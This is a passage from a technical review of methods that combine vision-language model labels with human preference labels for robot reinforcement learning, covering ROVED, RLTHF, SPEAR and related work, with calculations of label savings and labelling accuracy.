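| Pressing a button | 1,500 | 2,000 | 4,000 | 25% | 62.5% |
| Opening a drawer | 5,000 | 15,000 | 25,000 | 67% | 80% |

(The counts for pressing a button give 62.5%, so the paper's 63.5% is probably a slip.)

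Across the four tasks, ROVED used 8,500 human labels, 24,500 fewer than the 33,000 in PEBBLE's large budgets. The drawer-opening task accounted for 20,000 of the labels saved. ROVED saved 1,000 to 2,500 labels on each of the three easier tasks.

### How PEBBLE's budget affects the saving

Ghosh and colleagues set the budgets by running PEBBLE on each task with between 1,000 and 30,000 labels and looking for the smallest number that gave a success rate above 50%. They don't specify whether this number became the middle budget or the large one.

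A 50% success rate is low for a robot that has to open drawers, and the saving could be quite different at 95%. LIV's remaining mistakes might limit ROVED at that level, while PEBBLE, which trains only on the oracle's labels, could keep improving. Or PEBBLE might need so many labels to reach 95% that ROVED's advantage would grow.

PEBBLE may also have needed fewer labels than the large budget provided. Once its success rate levels off, as it must by 100%, extra labels only make ROVED's saving look bigger. If PEBBLE closes a window as reliably with 1,300 labels as with 2,000, the saving is 23% instead of 50%. ROVED might likewise have managed with fewer than 1,000 labels, in which case the comparison understates its saving.

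The videos on the project page suggest that PEBBLE's middle budgets were already enough to complete some tasks. Ghosh and colleagues describe PEBBLE's robots at these budgets as successful but clumsy. The robot closes the door inefficiently and needs several attempts to press the button or close the window. For the door and the window, ROVED used the same number of labels as PEBBLE's middle budget, so its advantage in those videos was better movement. ROVED is still ahead of PEBBLE at equal budgets in the learning curves, which average over five runs.

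A fairer measure would be the fewest labels each method needs to reach a fixed success rate, such as 90%. In 2025, Ghosh and colleagues came close to this by plotting success against the number of human labels for PrefVLM and PEBBLE. With similar plots for all eight tasks, readers could work out the saving at whatever success rate they need.

### SURF and MRN at equal budgets

PEBBLE dates from 2021, and later methods use human labels more efficiently. *SURF* (Park, Seo and colleagues, 2022) uses the reward model's confident predictions to label extra pairs, and crops segments to create more training examples. MRN, also from 2022, adjusts the reward model based on how well the policy's estimates of future reward agree with the human labels. Neither method uses a vision-language model.

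Ghosh and colleagues gave SURF and MRN the same number of oracle labels as ROVED. Both did moderately better than PEBBLE, but ROVED beat them on every task. SURF also trains on machine-made labels, so ROVED's lead can't come simply from having more of them. It more likely comes from LIV, which adds outside information from its training videos and the camera images, whereas SURF's extra labels come from a reward model whose only source of information is the oracle's labels.

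This comparison supports ROVED better than the headline percentages do, because it doesn't depend on a generous label budget for PEBBLE. But it doesn't show how many labels ROVED saves over the newer methods, because those were tested only with the same number of labels as ROVED. For example, if MRN needed 1,400 labels where PEBBLE needed 2,000, ROVED with 1,000 would save 29% compared with MRN.

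### How much of the gain comes from choosing the right pairs

To test how much the choice of pairs matters, Ghosh and colleagues ran a version of ROVED that sends random pairs to the oracle. It did reasonably well and could beat PEBBLE with the same number of labels, although the full method did better. They had found the same with PrefVLM in 2025. LIV's extra labels and its retraining can therefore save human labels even when the pairs are random.

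Ghosh and colleagues give two reasons why the full method does better. With random pairs, some of LIV's wrong labels reach the reward model, and some of the oracle's answers are wasted on pairs that weren't in doubt.

Only the second reason concerns deferral. The random version also drops the filter, so its reward model trains on labels that the full method would leave out or flip. Some of the gap, perhaps most of it, may come from the filter removing bad labels without human help. Separating the two effects would require a version that keeps the filter but sends the oracle random pairs, which neither paper includes.

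The table gives a rough estimate of how much deferral could achieve by itself, without the filter or any improvement in LIV. It assumes that LIV gets 30% of its labels wrong and the oracle gets none wrong, and compares random deferral with deferral based on a perfect signal, which sends the oracle only LIV's mistakes.

| Labels in the run | Wrong labels left, random deferral | Wrong labels left, perfect deferral |
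|---|---|---|
| 30,000, of which 1,000 from the oracle | 8,700 (29%) | 8,175 (27%) |
| 30,000, of which 5,000 from the oracle | 7,500 (25%) | 4,175 (14%) |
| 3,322, of which 1,000 from the oracle | 697 (21%) | 172 (5%) |

In the first row, which matches the design for tasks such as closing a door, even perfect deferral removes only 525 more wrong labels than random deferral. A filter that caught one in ten of LIV's mistakes would remove about 890 wrong labels. Choosing the right pairs to defer could matter much more for opening a drawer, where the oracle has a larger budget. It would also matter more if labelling stopped when the oracle's budget ran out, as in the last row.

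These counts leave out how the oracle's answers affect LIV. An answer on a disputed pair might improve LIV more than an answer on a random one, and LIV would then label later pairs better. But random sampling can catch pairs that LIV and the reward model both mislabel in the same way, which the filter never sends to the oracle.

When Ghosh and colleagues left LIV unchanged and trained only the reward model, the success rate rose at first and later dropped. They explain that LIV's labels became less suitable as the robot's behaviour changed. They report no such drop for the version that sent random pairs to the oracle, which suggests that retraining LIV contributes more than choosing which pairs to send.

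The choice of embedding model made less difference. On the sweeping task, ROVED did slightly better with DecisionNCE, another embedding model trained for robotics, than with LIV. Neither model's scores were enough on their own to train a successful robot.

Ghosh and colleagues don't report how often LIV was wrong in each of the filter's three groups, and they didn't in 2025 either. In a simulator, they could easily find out by checking LIV's answer for every pair against the true reward, which wouldn't use any of the label budget.

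### Reusing LIV on a second task

ROVED saved the most labels when LIV had already learned from a related task. Ghosh and colleagues tried two such transfers, one from opening a door to opening a drawer and the other from closing a window to opening one. The window transfer was already part of the 2025 tests. They carried over only LIV's added networks and trained the policy and the reward model from scratch.

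With transfer, ROVED matched PEBBLE on the drawer task using 2,500 labels instead of 25,000, a saving of 90%. It needed 5,000 without transfer, so most of the saving doesn't depend on transfer. The smallest saving in the transfer tests was 75%.

Ghosh and colleagues call these savings "cumulative", but the percentages again leave out the first task. If opening the door took 1,000 labels, as PrefVLM's tasks did in 2025, ROVED would have needed 3,500 labels for the door and the drawer together. PEBBLE would need about 27,000 for both, so ROVED saves 87%. Running ROVED separately on each task would take 6,000 labels, so transfer saves 42%.

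A model trained to prefer closed windows helps a robot open one, which is somewhat surprising. Perhaps LIV mainly learned what the simulated arm looks like and how it moves, which would help with any task in the same simulator. The model would gain this kind of knowledge from the inverse-dynamics loss, which doesn't depend on the task. Testing transfer between unrelated tasks, such as from closing a window to pressing a button, would show whether the tasks need to be similar.

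An earlier method could already transfer between tasks, although Ghosh and colleagues also describe this ability as absent from existing methods. *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL* (2022) describes a reward model trained on ten Meta-World tasks so that it can adapt to a new task with only a few more labels. With one-twentieth of the largest label budgets from the original PEBBLE tests, this method reached close to 100% success on almost all of the six unseen tasks, while PEBBLE learned nothing useful with so few labels.

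That is a 95% reduction, although the two results aren't directly comparable. The earlier method needed labels from ten other tasks, which the researchers computed from the simulator's rewards. ROVED needs only one earlier task. Reusing an adapted embedding model appears to be new.

### Gemini 1.5 Pro as the oracle

In a separate set of runs, Ghosh and colleagues used Gemini 1.5 Pro as the oracle. They followed the RL-VLM-F setup, with a standard budget of 20,000 Gemini labels. RL-VLM-F needs more comparisons than PEBBLE because it compares single images, which carry less information than 50-step segments. Because of the cost, they ran only some of the tasks.

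ROVED matched or outperformed RL-VLM-F with half as many Gemini labels. But RL-VLM-F already works without human labels, so this saves computing costs and waiting time. In this setup, a small model defers to a large one. Ghosh and colleagues didn't test a three-level version in which Gemini would pass its own uncertain comparisons to a person.

Each Gemini query took about 5 seconds, while the embedding model, LIV, needed less than 0.009 seconds per label. That is a ratio of about 560, not the more than three orders of magnitude that Ghosh and colleagues describe. The gain for a whole run is much smaller, because Gemini still answers thousands of queries. Sending 20,000 queries to Gemini one after another would take 28 hours. ROVED roughly halves that time, because Gemini would answer 10,000 in 14 hours and LIV could label the other 10,000 in 90 seconds. Gemini 1.5 Pro is a 2024 model, so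 its speed and price are a poor guide to those of large VLMs now.

These runs are still useful for judging how the scheme would work with human labellers, because Gemini, unlike a scripted teacher, makes mistakes. With Gemini as the oracle, ROVED performed at least as well as RL-VLM-F. But RL-VLM-F also trains on Gemini's wrong labels, so the comparison doesn't show how much those labels hurt performance.

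### From labels to hours of human work

Ghosh and colleagues' project page lists the label counts but doesn't say who gave the labels, and its text mentions no code that might settle this. As with PrefVLM, the numbers suggest a scripted teacher, since five runs each of ROVED, SURF, MRN and PEBBLE (at both of PEBBLE's budgets) would require 275,000 labels for opening a drawer alone.

At 200 comparisons an hour, ROVED would save a person five hours of labeling on closing a door and 100 hours on opening a drawer, from 125 hours to 25. (The section on DAPPER gives measured times for human answers.) *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL* calls thousands of labels an unreasonable demand on a person and considers about a hundred realistic. Even after the savings, ROVED's budgets are 10 to 50 times that number.

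Some comparisons also take people more effort than others. When the few-shot researchers tried their method with real users, they chose pairs on which several copies of the reward model disagreed. The two segments often looked identical to the users because the robot's joint positions differed only slightly. In response, the researchers added more random pairs and let users skip the difficult ones. A count of labels doesn't include the time people spend on pairs they skip.

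Each label might take a person less time with ROVED than with PEBBLE, because disputed pairs may be easier to judge than the close pairs PEBBLE tends to select. If so, halving the number of labels would cut the working time by more than half. Testing this would require timing people on both kinds of pairs and recording how often they skip pairs or make mistakes.

ROVED spreads its questions out over training, which could also be inconvenient for the person answering them. With 5,000 labels for opening a drawer, the program would prompt the person again at least 149 times, each time with a batch of up to 32 comparisons that takes about ten minutes to label. Between batches, the person would have to wait while the robot practises or leave and come back. Label counts leave out this waiting time for PEBBLE too, since it also asks its questions in batches during training.

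## RLTHF: humans correcting labels a model has already given

PrefVLM and ROVED send comparisons to a human while the robot is still practising. Another approach is to have a model label a whole dataset, train on those labels, and use the results to decide which labels people should correct. *RLTHF* (reinforcement learning from targeted human feedback; Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) is the most fully worked example, although it deals with text. On two datasets, it came close to the results of full human labelling with 6% to 7% of the human labels. But the "human" labels came from existing datasets, and a reward model had reversed 20% to 25% of them beforehand.

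### One round of correction

The method works as follows:

1. GPT-4o reads a description of the task and the criteria, then labels every pair of texts.
2. A reward model, built on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, trains on these labels with the Bradley-Terry formula.
3. The program scores both texts in each pair and subtracts the score of the rejected text from the score of the chosen one.
4. It sorts the pairs by this gap, from the largest to the most negative.
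5. Humans label some of the pairs near the bottom.
6. The program assembles a cleaner training set, trains a new reward model on it and returns to step 3.

A large positive gap means that the reward model scores the text GPT-4o chose much higher than the other text, and a negative gap means that it scores the other text higher. The reward model is scoring pairs it was trained on, so it could have memorized the labels, which would make every gap positive. To limit this, Xu and colleagues train for only two passes through the data and use the version that does best on held-out pairs.

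Plotted in order, the gaps form a falling curve. The program looks for two sharp changes in its slope, the "elbow" on the left and the "knee" on the right. It also marks a "reflection point", where the gap is the negative of its value at the elbow, such as −3 if the gap at the elbow is 3.

| Part of the ranking | What happens to GPT-4o's labels |
|---|---|
| Above the elbow | The program keeps them for the next round |
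| Between the elbow and the knee | The program keeps some and leaves out those closest to the knee |
| Between the knee and the reflection point | Humans label pairs, starting at the reflection point |
| Below the reflection point | The program reverses them, as PrefVLM does with its most contradicted labels |

Two settings control the next training set. The back-off ratio sets how far above the knee the program stops keeping labels. It starts at 60% and falls to 10% in later rounds, as the data becomes cleaner. The amplification ratio is how many times each human label appears, normally four, so that GPT-4o's labels don't outweigh the few human ones.

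### Results on conversations and summaries

HH-RLHF, the first dataset, has 161,000 pairs of chatbot replies, compared for helpfulness and harmlessness. The second, TL;DR, has 93,000 pairs of summaries of Reddit posts. Xu and colleagues ran the rounds on a random quarter of each dataset, and humans labelled 4% of that quarter per round. For HH-RLHF, that was about 1,600 labels a round and about 9,700 over six rounds, or 6% of the full dataset. The reward model from the last round then labelled the full dataset.

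On HH-RLHF, GPT-4o's labels were right 74.7% of the time, and the reward model reached 89.6% on separate test pairs. On TL;DR, accuracy rose from 78.8% to 88.0% with 7% human labels. With 10% human labels, a version that started from the weaker GPT-4o mini ended within half a percentage point of the GPT-4o version on both datasets.

These gains are larger than the human labels could produce by replacing machine labels one for one. If accuracy on the full HH-RLHF dataset matches accuracy on the test pairs, GPT-4o gets about 41,000 labels wrong and the final reward model about 17,000. The 9,700 human labels would then remove about 24,000 errors, or about 2.5 per label. In the deferral example in the first section, each human label replaced one machine label, so it could remove at most one error. In RLTHF, the reward model learns from the corrections and applies them to similar pairs that no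 human has seen.

For the same number of human labels, RLTHF gained 15.9 times as much accuracy on HH-RLHF, and 5.3 times as much on TL;DR, as sending random pairs to humans. But the random version mixed human labels with GPT-4o's without amplification, back-off or repeated rounds, so these figures don't isolate the benefit of choosing which pairs humans label.

Another test suggests that choosing the right pairs helps little by itself. Xu and colleagues started from GPT-4o mini's labels and ran five rounds. By the end, humans had labelled a fifth of the pairs in use.

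| Version | HH-RLHF accuracy after five rounds | TL;DR accuracy after five rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Before any correction | 75.0% | 74.7% |
| No human labels | 75.7% | 75.2% |
| Human labels, no amplification or back-off | 75.8% | 76.0% |
| Full method | 87.7% | 83.7% |

Xu and colleagues explain that, without back-off, wrong labels stay in the training data and make other wrong labels harder to find. A robot scheme that copied only RLTHF's way of choosing pairs might therefore gain very little.

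The last test used the labels to train a small language model with direct preference optimization, which learns from comparisons without a separate reward model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet compared the trained model's answers with those of the same model before this training. With RLTHF's labels, the trained model won 58.1% of comparisons on HH-RLHF, compared with 55.7% for full human labelling, 52.5% for the random version and 49.2% for GPT-4o's labels alone. On TL;DR, the figures were 62.3%, 60.2%, 59.8% and 59.2%, in the same order. RLTHF's lead over full human labelling is about two points, close to the smallest difference that 4,000 test items can reliably detect.

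### Where the "human" labels came from

Both datasets in these experiments already contained human labels, so whenever the method called for a human, the program looked one up instead of asking a person for a new label. The results therefore count the labels used but don't measure how long people would take to provide them.

Before their experiments, Xu and colleagues also trained a reward model on all the original human labels and reversed every label that the model contradicted (25% of them in HH-RLHF and 20% in TL;DR). They treated the altered labels as the truth in all the experiments, including the "full human labelling" baseline. They explained that the original labels contained many mistakes, which would have been mixed in with the hard pairs that RLTHF sends to humans and would have spread to later rounds.

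The alteration seemed to improve the labels. On HH-RLHF, the language model's win rate was 55.7% with the altered labels and 51.0% with the originals. But the alteration also made the test easier for RLTHF. The method looks for labels that a reward model contradicts, and the labels treated as correct in the test had already been adjusted to agree with a reward model. Real people would give some answers that no reward model could predict, probably most often on the hard pairs, so the 6% figure is likely to be optimistic.

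### How correction differs from deferral

Deferral usually uses information about a single comparison, such as the model's confidence in its answer. Correction can catch confident mistakes because it checks how well a label fits with all the others, which is known only after a round of training. Suppose a VLM compares thousands of pairs of images of a drawer and usually prefers the more open one. In one pair, a reflection makes a closed drawer look open, and the VLM picks that image with 95% confidence. A scheme that defers low-confidence answers would keep this label. A reward model trained on all the labels would probably score the open drawer higher, so the gap between the chosen and rejected images' scores would be negative and the label could go to a human.

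PrefVLM falls somewhere between the two. Its loss on a label depends only on the gap between the two scores, so sorting labels by loss gives the same order as RLTHF's ranking. But PrefVLM sends the human a random sample from its middle group, whereas RLTHF starts with the most contradicted labels that it hasn't reversed. PrefVLM's reward model also trains while the robot's behavior is changing, whereas RLTHF completes a training run on a fixed dataset before each check. RLTHF therefore suits recorded robot data better than a robot that learns from labels as they arrive.

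Despite its name, *Human-Corrected Labels Learning* (2025), a method for labelling ordinary images, uses deferral based on disagreement. The program accepts a label when several VLMs agree and asks a human when they don't.

RLTHF also doesn't show whether a model's own confidence is lower when it is wrong, because the prompt asks GPT-4o only for a reason and a choice. The reward model's gap does help identify errors, since the share of correct labels falls from the top of the ranking to the bottom. Xu and colleagues don't report an AUROC for this.

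### Mistakes that fit the rest of the data

Like PrefVLM's filter, correction misses any mistake that the reward model has learned. Whether a systematic mistake gets learned depends on what causes it.

Some systematic mistakes have nothing to do with what the images show. In *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026), a VLM compared pairs of images from four Meta-World tasks, seeing each pair in both orders. On every task, at least 80% of its choices favoured the second image. A reward model can't learn this preference because it scores each image separately and has no information about the order. If the program shuffles the order, the resulting errors look like random noise, and many of them should clash with the correct labels, provided there are enough correct labels. But on the drawer-opening and door-opening tasks, the VLM did no better than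 always giving the most common answer.

Mistakes about what the images show are harder to catch. Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan (2026), in *FailBench*, tested how well 13 models judged whether robots had completed their tasks, and found that the models tended to answer "success" when the evidence was ambiguous. On assembly tasks that depend on physical contact, no model had a balanced accuracy above 0.60, where 0.5 is chance. Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026), in *RoboReward*, describe a task in which a robot had to put a toy monkey on a towel. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a model trained for robotics, gave the top score to a video that ended with the monkey still in the air above the towel.

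If a labeller makes the same mistake every time, the reward model learns it, as in the PrefVLM example of the covered door handle. The wrong labels then rank at the top, where RLTHF keeps them and trains on them again. Checking the labels with a second VLM may not help because, as Liang and colleagues point out, related models can agree because they inherited the same bias.

RLTHF has one safeguard against this. Before making any corrections, the user checks a small sample from the top of the ranking, less than 0.1% of the data. Low agreement with GPT-4o's labels would suggest that the model has misunderstood the task. This check can catch a general misunderstanding but not a narrow one. If 2% of the labels at the top share a mistake, a sample of 40 will contain about one of them, and agreement will still be around 98%.

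### Human checks in robot datasets

No robot study appears to have measured how much effort people save by correcting a model's labels. People have checked machine-made labels in several projects, but usually to show that the data is reliable.

RoboReward's test set is the clearest example. It contains 2,831 robot videos, each with a progress score from 1 to 5. Human evaluators had scored 1,000 of them for an earlier project. Most of the others come from successful demonstrations, and an automated process turned some of these into failures by cutting the video short or pairing it with a different instruction. One person then checked each example while viewing the video, the score and GPT-5 mini's reason for accepting the score. Lee and colleagues discarded the examples that failed instead of correcting them. They don't report how long the checking took or how many examples they discarded,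 so readers can't tell how often the automated scores were wrong. Seeing the model's reasoning may also have made people more likely to agree with it. The 45,072 training examples had no such check.

The RoboReward experiments give some idea of how much a robot gains from better labels. A real robot arm learned two tasks from either human rewards or the scores of a trained RoboReward model. With human rewards, it succeeded in 75% of trials at moving the toy monkey and 90% at opening a drawer, compared with 50% and 80% with the model's scores. Each result comes from only 20 trials, so the differences are five successes on the first task and two on the second. Each training run lasted 6,000 steps, with at most 70 steps per episode, so a person had to judge at least 86 episodes. If runs are this short, one person could judge every episode, and correcting a model's labels instead would save little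 effort.

In another project, correcting the labels made almost no difference. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *FailPatch*, divided 200 failed attempts by a simulated robot into chunks of 50 steps and had GPT-5.5 mark the chunk where each attempt started to go wrong. People marked the same attempts and chose the same chunk as GPT-5.5 in 112 cases. Their choice was within one chunk of GPT-5.5's in 160 cases and within two in 190. Replacing GPT-5.5's marks with the human ones changed 88 labels and raised the robot's success rate from 60.5% to 61.0%, or two more successes in 400 trials. Yu and colleagues don't say how long the human marking took. GPT-5.5 also gave a confidence value with each mark, but the comparison doesn't show whether those values were lower for the 88 marks that people changed.

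*PhAIL* (2026) is a benchmark in which real robots move objects between bins. A program detected successful placements from gripper data, without using a VLM. Its count matched the operator's in 573 of 995 episodes, and one annotator reviewed the other 422 (42%). The annotator usually confirmed the program's suggestions and set only the times of the placements, because the operator's count was final. Review could be limited to those 422 episodes only because the operator had already counted the successes in all 995.

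Checking a random sample takes much less work, but it measures the error rate without fixing the errors. In *Bridging Frontier Reasoning and Robot Execution* (2026), researchers reviewed 50 robot video segments and agreed with the simulator's label for the handled object in 48. With a sample this small, the true agreement rate could plausibly be between 87% and 99%.

Having people correct a model's labels could save the most work where they still label everything from scratch. For *HELP* (Zhai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), annotators marked 464,446 progress points in 35,230 robot videos, about 13 per video. A model could suggest these points for people to correct. Timing annotators on the same videos with and without the suggestions would show how much work this saves.

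## SPEAR: a model that may decline to compare

PrefVLM, ROVED and RLTHF all find doubtful labels by checking them against a reward model. *SPEAR* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler signal, the labeller's own refusal to answer. It trains a robot on comparisons by a VLM that may answer "first" or "second", or decline to compare them. A small network predicts which pairs the VLM will answer, so that the program can ask only about those.

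SPEAR involves no human and, like RL-VLM-F, discards the pairs on which the VLM abstains. A hybrid scheme would send those pairs to a person, so SPEAR's abstention figures roughly indicate how much work that person would have. In tests on nearly identical images, the VLMs abstained on about three quarters of the pairs, and more than a third of the answers they gave were wrong.

### How the VLM compares two images

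Each segment in SPEAR is a single image. In the simulated experiments, the VLM is InternVL3-78B, an open-weight model. It receives 40 pairs for every 10,000 steps the robot takes, and when it abstains, it doesn't get a replacement pair.

Wu and colleagues started with the prompt from RL-VLM-F, but the VLM's choice depended on the order of the images, and the VLM often favoured the later one. It also sometimes attributed a detail of one image to the other. Their own prompt has the VLM describe each image separately before comparing them, and encourages it to be cautious. They report that the robot learned with this prompt but not with the original.

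### Why the most uncertain pairs may have no answer

A program can save labels by asking about the pairs whose outcome it is least able to predict, but some pairs are hard to predict because they have no clear answer. *Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a robot learning how fast its user wants it to move, between 0 and 10 metres per second. Asking whether 4.9 is better than 5.1 would halve the range, but nobody watching the robot could tell the two speeds apart.

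Bıyık and colleagues also examined volume removal, a popular rule that picks the question expected to rule out the most hypotheses. They proved that showing the same movement twice gets the highest possible score under this rule. Lee and colleagues' rule in PEBBLE, which picks the pairs whose predicted preference is closest to 50:50, has the same weakness, because a reward model gives two identical images the same score.

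Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, proposed a way around this. A 50:50 prediction can mean that every plausible version of the reward model is undecided, or that the versions are confident but contradict each other. An answer is useful only in the second case, because it then shows which versions are wrong. Houlsby and colleagues therefore subtract the uncertainty of the individual versions from the overall uncertainty. The difference, the expected information gain, is zero for two identical images.

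SPEAR multiplies this gain by the predicted chance D that the VLM will answer:

$$\text{score} = D \times \big( H[y] - \mathbb{E}_\theta\, H[y \mid \theta] \big)$$

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty that equals 1 bit for a 50:50 prediction and 0 for a fully certain one. H[y] is the entropy of the average prediction, and the other term is the average entropy of the individual versions θ. If an abstention gives the reward model no information, the score is the expected information from the query.

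The table works this out for four invented pairs, using two versions of the reward model.

| Pair | Chance that the first image is better, by version | Entropy of the average | Information gain | Chance of an answer | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical images | 50% and 50% | 1.00 | 0 | 10% | 0 |
| Similar images, versions disagree | 95% and 5% | 1.00 | 0.71 | 20% | 0.14 |
| Different images, versions disagree | 90% and 20% | 0.99 | 0.40 | 90% | 0.36 |
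| Very different images, versions agree | 95% and 95% | 0.29 | 0 | 95% | 0 |

Ranked by entropy alone, the top three pairs are nearly tied, with the two that the VLM probably won't answer slightly ahead. Ranking by the chance of an answer alone would select the last pair, from which the reward model would learn almost nothing. The third pair has the highest combined score. SPEAR then chooses a varied batch from the high-scoring pairs, so that the batch isn't 40 versions of the same question.

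SPEAR may not compute the full information gain. Wu and colleagues write that they estimate it by standard practice and cite PEBBLE, which uses either the entropy of the prediction or the disagreement between several reward models. If SPEAR uses entropy, the identical images score 0.10 instead of 0, and only the predicted chance of an answer keeps them out of the batch.

### Predicting whether the VLM will answer

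The predictor takes its input from the VLM's vision encoder, the part that turns an image into numbers. It measures how similar the two images are as a whole and then compares them region by region, because an overall summary can miss small differences, such as a gripper that is slightly more open in one image. It learns from the VLM's earlier responses, each labeled as an answer or an abstention, and retrains after every round of queries.

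Neural networks often give probabilities that are too high or too low, so Wu and colleagues adjust the predictor's output with temperature scaling. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) compared several such corrections and found this one the simplest and often the most effective. It has a single setting, the temperature T. For a yes-or-no prediction p, the corrected value is

$$p_T = \frac{p^{1/T}}{p^{1/T} + (1-p)^{1/T}}$$

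A temperature above 1 pulls predictions towards 50%, and one below 1 pushes them towards 0% or 100%. With T = 2, a prediction of 95% becomes 81%, 80% becomes 67% and 20% becomes 33%. SPEAR sets T to the value that makes the outcomes of a set of already resolved queries most probable. It refits T from time to time on its most recent queries, because the VLM may abstain more or less often as the robot's behaviour changes.

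Temperature scaling keeps yes-or-no predictions in the same order, so it changes calibration but not error ranking. The temperature still matters in SPEAR, which multiplies the prediction by the information gain. Suppose one pair has a 90% predicted chance of an answer and a gain of 0.3, and another has a 50% chance and a gain of 0.5. The scores are 0.27 and 0.25, so the first pair ranks higher. Setting T = 2 lowers the 90% to 75% and leaves the 50% unchanged, so the first score drops to 0.225 and the second pair ranks higher.

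The method needs enough suitable data. Mattei and Loureiro note in *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (2026) that the temperature is usually fitted on fresh examples. Wu and colleagues don't say how many recent queries they use or whether the predictor has already trained on them. If it has, its predictions will fit those queries unusually well, and the correction will be too weak. Mattei and Loureiro also show that if the predictor gets every example in the set right, the best-fitting temperature is zero, which turns every prediction into 0% or 100%. They suggest ruling out temperatures below 1 to prevent this.

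Wu and colleagues tested the predictor on VLM responses from a drawer-opening task. They used the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome. Perfect prediction scores 0, and always predicting 50% scores 0.25. Temperature scaling improved the score from 0.161 to 0.152. In a separate comparison, the predictor scored 0.154 with whole-image features alone and 0.151 with regional features added. It therefore predicts abstentions moderately well, and most of its accuracy comes from the whole-image features, a simple measure of how alike the images are.

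A hybrid scheme could use such a predictor to send pairs the VLM is unlikely to answer straight to a person, without waiting about 30 seconds for the VLM to abstain. If the VLM abstains on more pairs than the person can label, the scheme could also use the predictor to rank them, which the abstentions alone don't allow. But the predictor only estimates whether the VLM will answer, and catching wrong labels requires an estimate of whether the answer will be right.

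### Abstention and accuracy by frame gap

Wu and colleagues measured both with images from recorded demonstrations. For each of four tasks, they took pairs of frames from a single demonstration and varied the number of frames between them. Frames that are farther apart usually differ more in progress, because a demonstration moves towards the goal. The researchers averaged the results of five open-weight VLMs from the Qwen3-VL, InternVL3 and InternVL3.5 families.

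As the gap grew, abstention fell from 75.9% to 28.3%, and accuracy on the answered pairs rose from 61.5% to 99.7%. The table converts these averages into human work per 100 pairs, assuming that a person labels every pair on which the VLM abstains. Wu and colleagues don't report the numbers of answered pairs and wrong labels, which are calculated here from the published percentages.

| Frames apart | Tasks with data | Pairs for the human | Pairs the VLM answers | Accuracy of its answers | Wrong VLM labels kept |
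|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 4 | 75.9 | 24.1 | 61.5% | 9.3 |
| 6–10 | 4 | 70.5 | 29.5 | 84.9% | 4.5 |
| 11–20 | 4 | 67.4 | 32.6 | 97.1% | 0.9 |
| 21–30 | 3 | 48.3 | 51.7 | 99.2% | 0.4 |
| 31 or more | 2 | 28.3 | 71.7 | 99.7% | 0.2 |

At the smallest gaps, the scheme would save little work and leave many errors, because the human would label about 76 of the 100 pairs and about 9 of the VLM's 24 answers would be wrong. At the largest gaps, the human would still label about 28 pairs, although the VLM's answers are nearly all right. The VLM would probably have answered many of those 28 correctly.

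The middle row is perhaps the most discouraging for a hybrid scheme. For pairs 11 to 20 frames apart, 97% of the VLM's answers are correct, but it abstains two thirds of the time. A person would spend hours on comparisons that the VLM might well have got right.

The VLM abstains more often in rows with harder pairs, but within the top row its abstentions only weakly predict which answers would be wrong. If it had guessed at random on the 76 pairs where it abstained, it would have made about 38 mistakes on them, in addition to the 9 on the pairs it answered. Deferring 76% of the pairs this way would catch 80% of the mistakes, while deferring the same number at random would catch 76%. The corresponding AUROC for ranking errors is about 0.54, where 0.5 is chance. A hybrid scheme would do better on a mixture of easy and hard pairs, because it would defer more of the hard ones.

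The averages also combine very different results across tasks. At the smallest gaps, the VLMs abstained on 89% of pairs for closing a door and 61% for opening a drawer. That leaves about 3 wrong labels per 100 pairs for the door and 15 for the drawer. The number of pairs humans must compare therefore depends on how readily a VLM abstains on a given task, which users can't set directly as they could a confidence threshold.

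Wu and colleagues cite an average accuracy of 92.3% as evidence that VLM feedback is reliable. That average depends on how much the images in each pair differ. A robot that has nearly mastered a task produces many pairs of similar images, for which the VLM's accuracy may be closer to 61.5%.

### Limits of the frame-gap test

Abstention fell partly because the set of tasks changed. Only the drawer-opening and button-pressing tasks have frames more than 30 apart. On those two tasks alone, abstention fell from 69% to 28%, which is a large drop but smaller than the overall one.

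Pairs from a single demonstration are also simpler than the ones a robot produces in training. Both frames come from the same successful attempt, so they mostly differ in how far the task has progressed. In training, the VLM compares separate attempts, including failures in which the arm misses the handle or knocks the object away. Two failures can look very different without either being clearly better. Accuracy on such pairs could be much lower than 99.7%, and Wu and colleagues don't report how many of the VLM's labels were right during training.

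A similar test on pairs from a different source supports the general trend. In *PRIMT*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) had human experts label 200 pairs of robot trajectories from the button-pressing task. A VLM's accuracy generally rose with the visual difference between the two trajectories. They divided the pairs into 20 groups of only about ten each, so the exact shape of the trend is uncertain.

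Wu and colleagues tested a "conservative" and a "radical" prompt, but their published table covers only the conservative one. They argue that the VLMs abstain because they lack visual evidence, and that the prompt only reveals this lack. Results for the radical prompt would help test this by showing how often the VLMs are right when pushed to choose. If the VLMs were right 90% of the time at middle gaps, most of the deferred pairs there would not need a person.

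### Which abstentions need a person

Like the -1 label in RL-VLM-F, an abstention in SPEAR doesn't distinguish true ties from pairs that a person could judge. People also find close pairs hard to compare, as the section on DAPPER describes.

Sometimes a different kind of data can settle the comparison without a person. In PRIMT, a VLM and a text-only language model each label every pair. The text model uses the recorded positions of the gripper and the objects. In one example, the robot failed to open a door in both attempts. The VLM rated the failures as similar and chose neither, but the text model chose the attempt in which the gripper moved steadily towards the handle. The text model also made mistakes. In another example, it labelled two attempts equally successful when only one had opened the door.

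PRIMT also bases its abstentions on a graded signal. It asks each model the same question several times with the order of the trajectories shuffled, then averages the model's stated confidence and the share of answers that agree. It marks a pair as undecided if both models have low confidence. A hybrid scheme could rank undecided pairs by these numbers and send only the least certain to a person. No human answered the undecided pairs in PRIMT either, so the benefit of human answers is unknown.

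Discarding undecided pairs may lose little. When Lee and colleagues tested simulated teachers in B-Pref, those that skipped some pairs or declared ties on close ones produced better results on a four-legged robot than the one that always picked the correct winner. Treating abstentions as ties may work just as well as paying people to resolve them, so it would be worth testing first.

### Fewer queries for the same success rate

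Wu and colleagues counted the queries that SPEAR and RL-VLM-F each needed to reach a 30% success rate on a drawer-opening task. RL-VLM-F picks its pairs at random.

| | RL-VLM-F | SPEAR |
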